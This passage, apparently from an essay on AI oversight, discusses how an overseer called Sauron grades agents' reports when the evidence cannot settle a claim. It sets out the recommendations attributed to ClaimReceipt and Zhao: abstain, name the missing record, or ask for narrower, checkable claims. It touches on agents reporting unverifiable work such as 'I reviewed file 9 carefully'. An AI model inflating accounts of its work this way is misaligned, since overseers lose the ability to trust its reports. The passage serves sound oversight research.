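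An overseer has to decide how to treat claims that the evidence can't settle. Sauron has no "undecidable" verdict. If it runs out of budget before settling a criterion, it counts the criterion as unmet and notes that evidence was missing. That may be a sensible default for grading, but treating an undecidable claim in a report as false would penalise honest agents for gaps in the log. According to *ClaimReceipt*, the evidence sometimes justifies only abstaining. Zhao recommends naming the record that would have settled the claim, so that the developer can start keeping it. When no such record is possible, the overseer can ask for a narrower claim. For example, the agent could replace "I reviewed file 9 carefully", which no log can confirm, with "I opened all 640 lines of file 9", which software can check.
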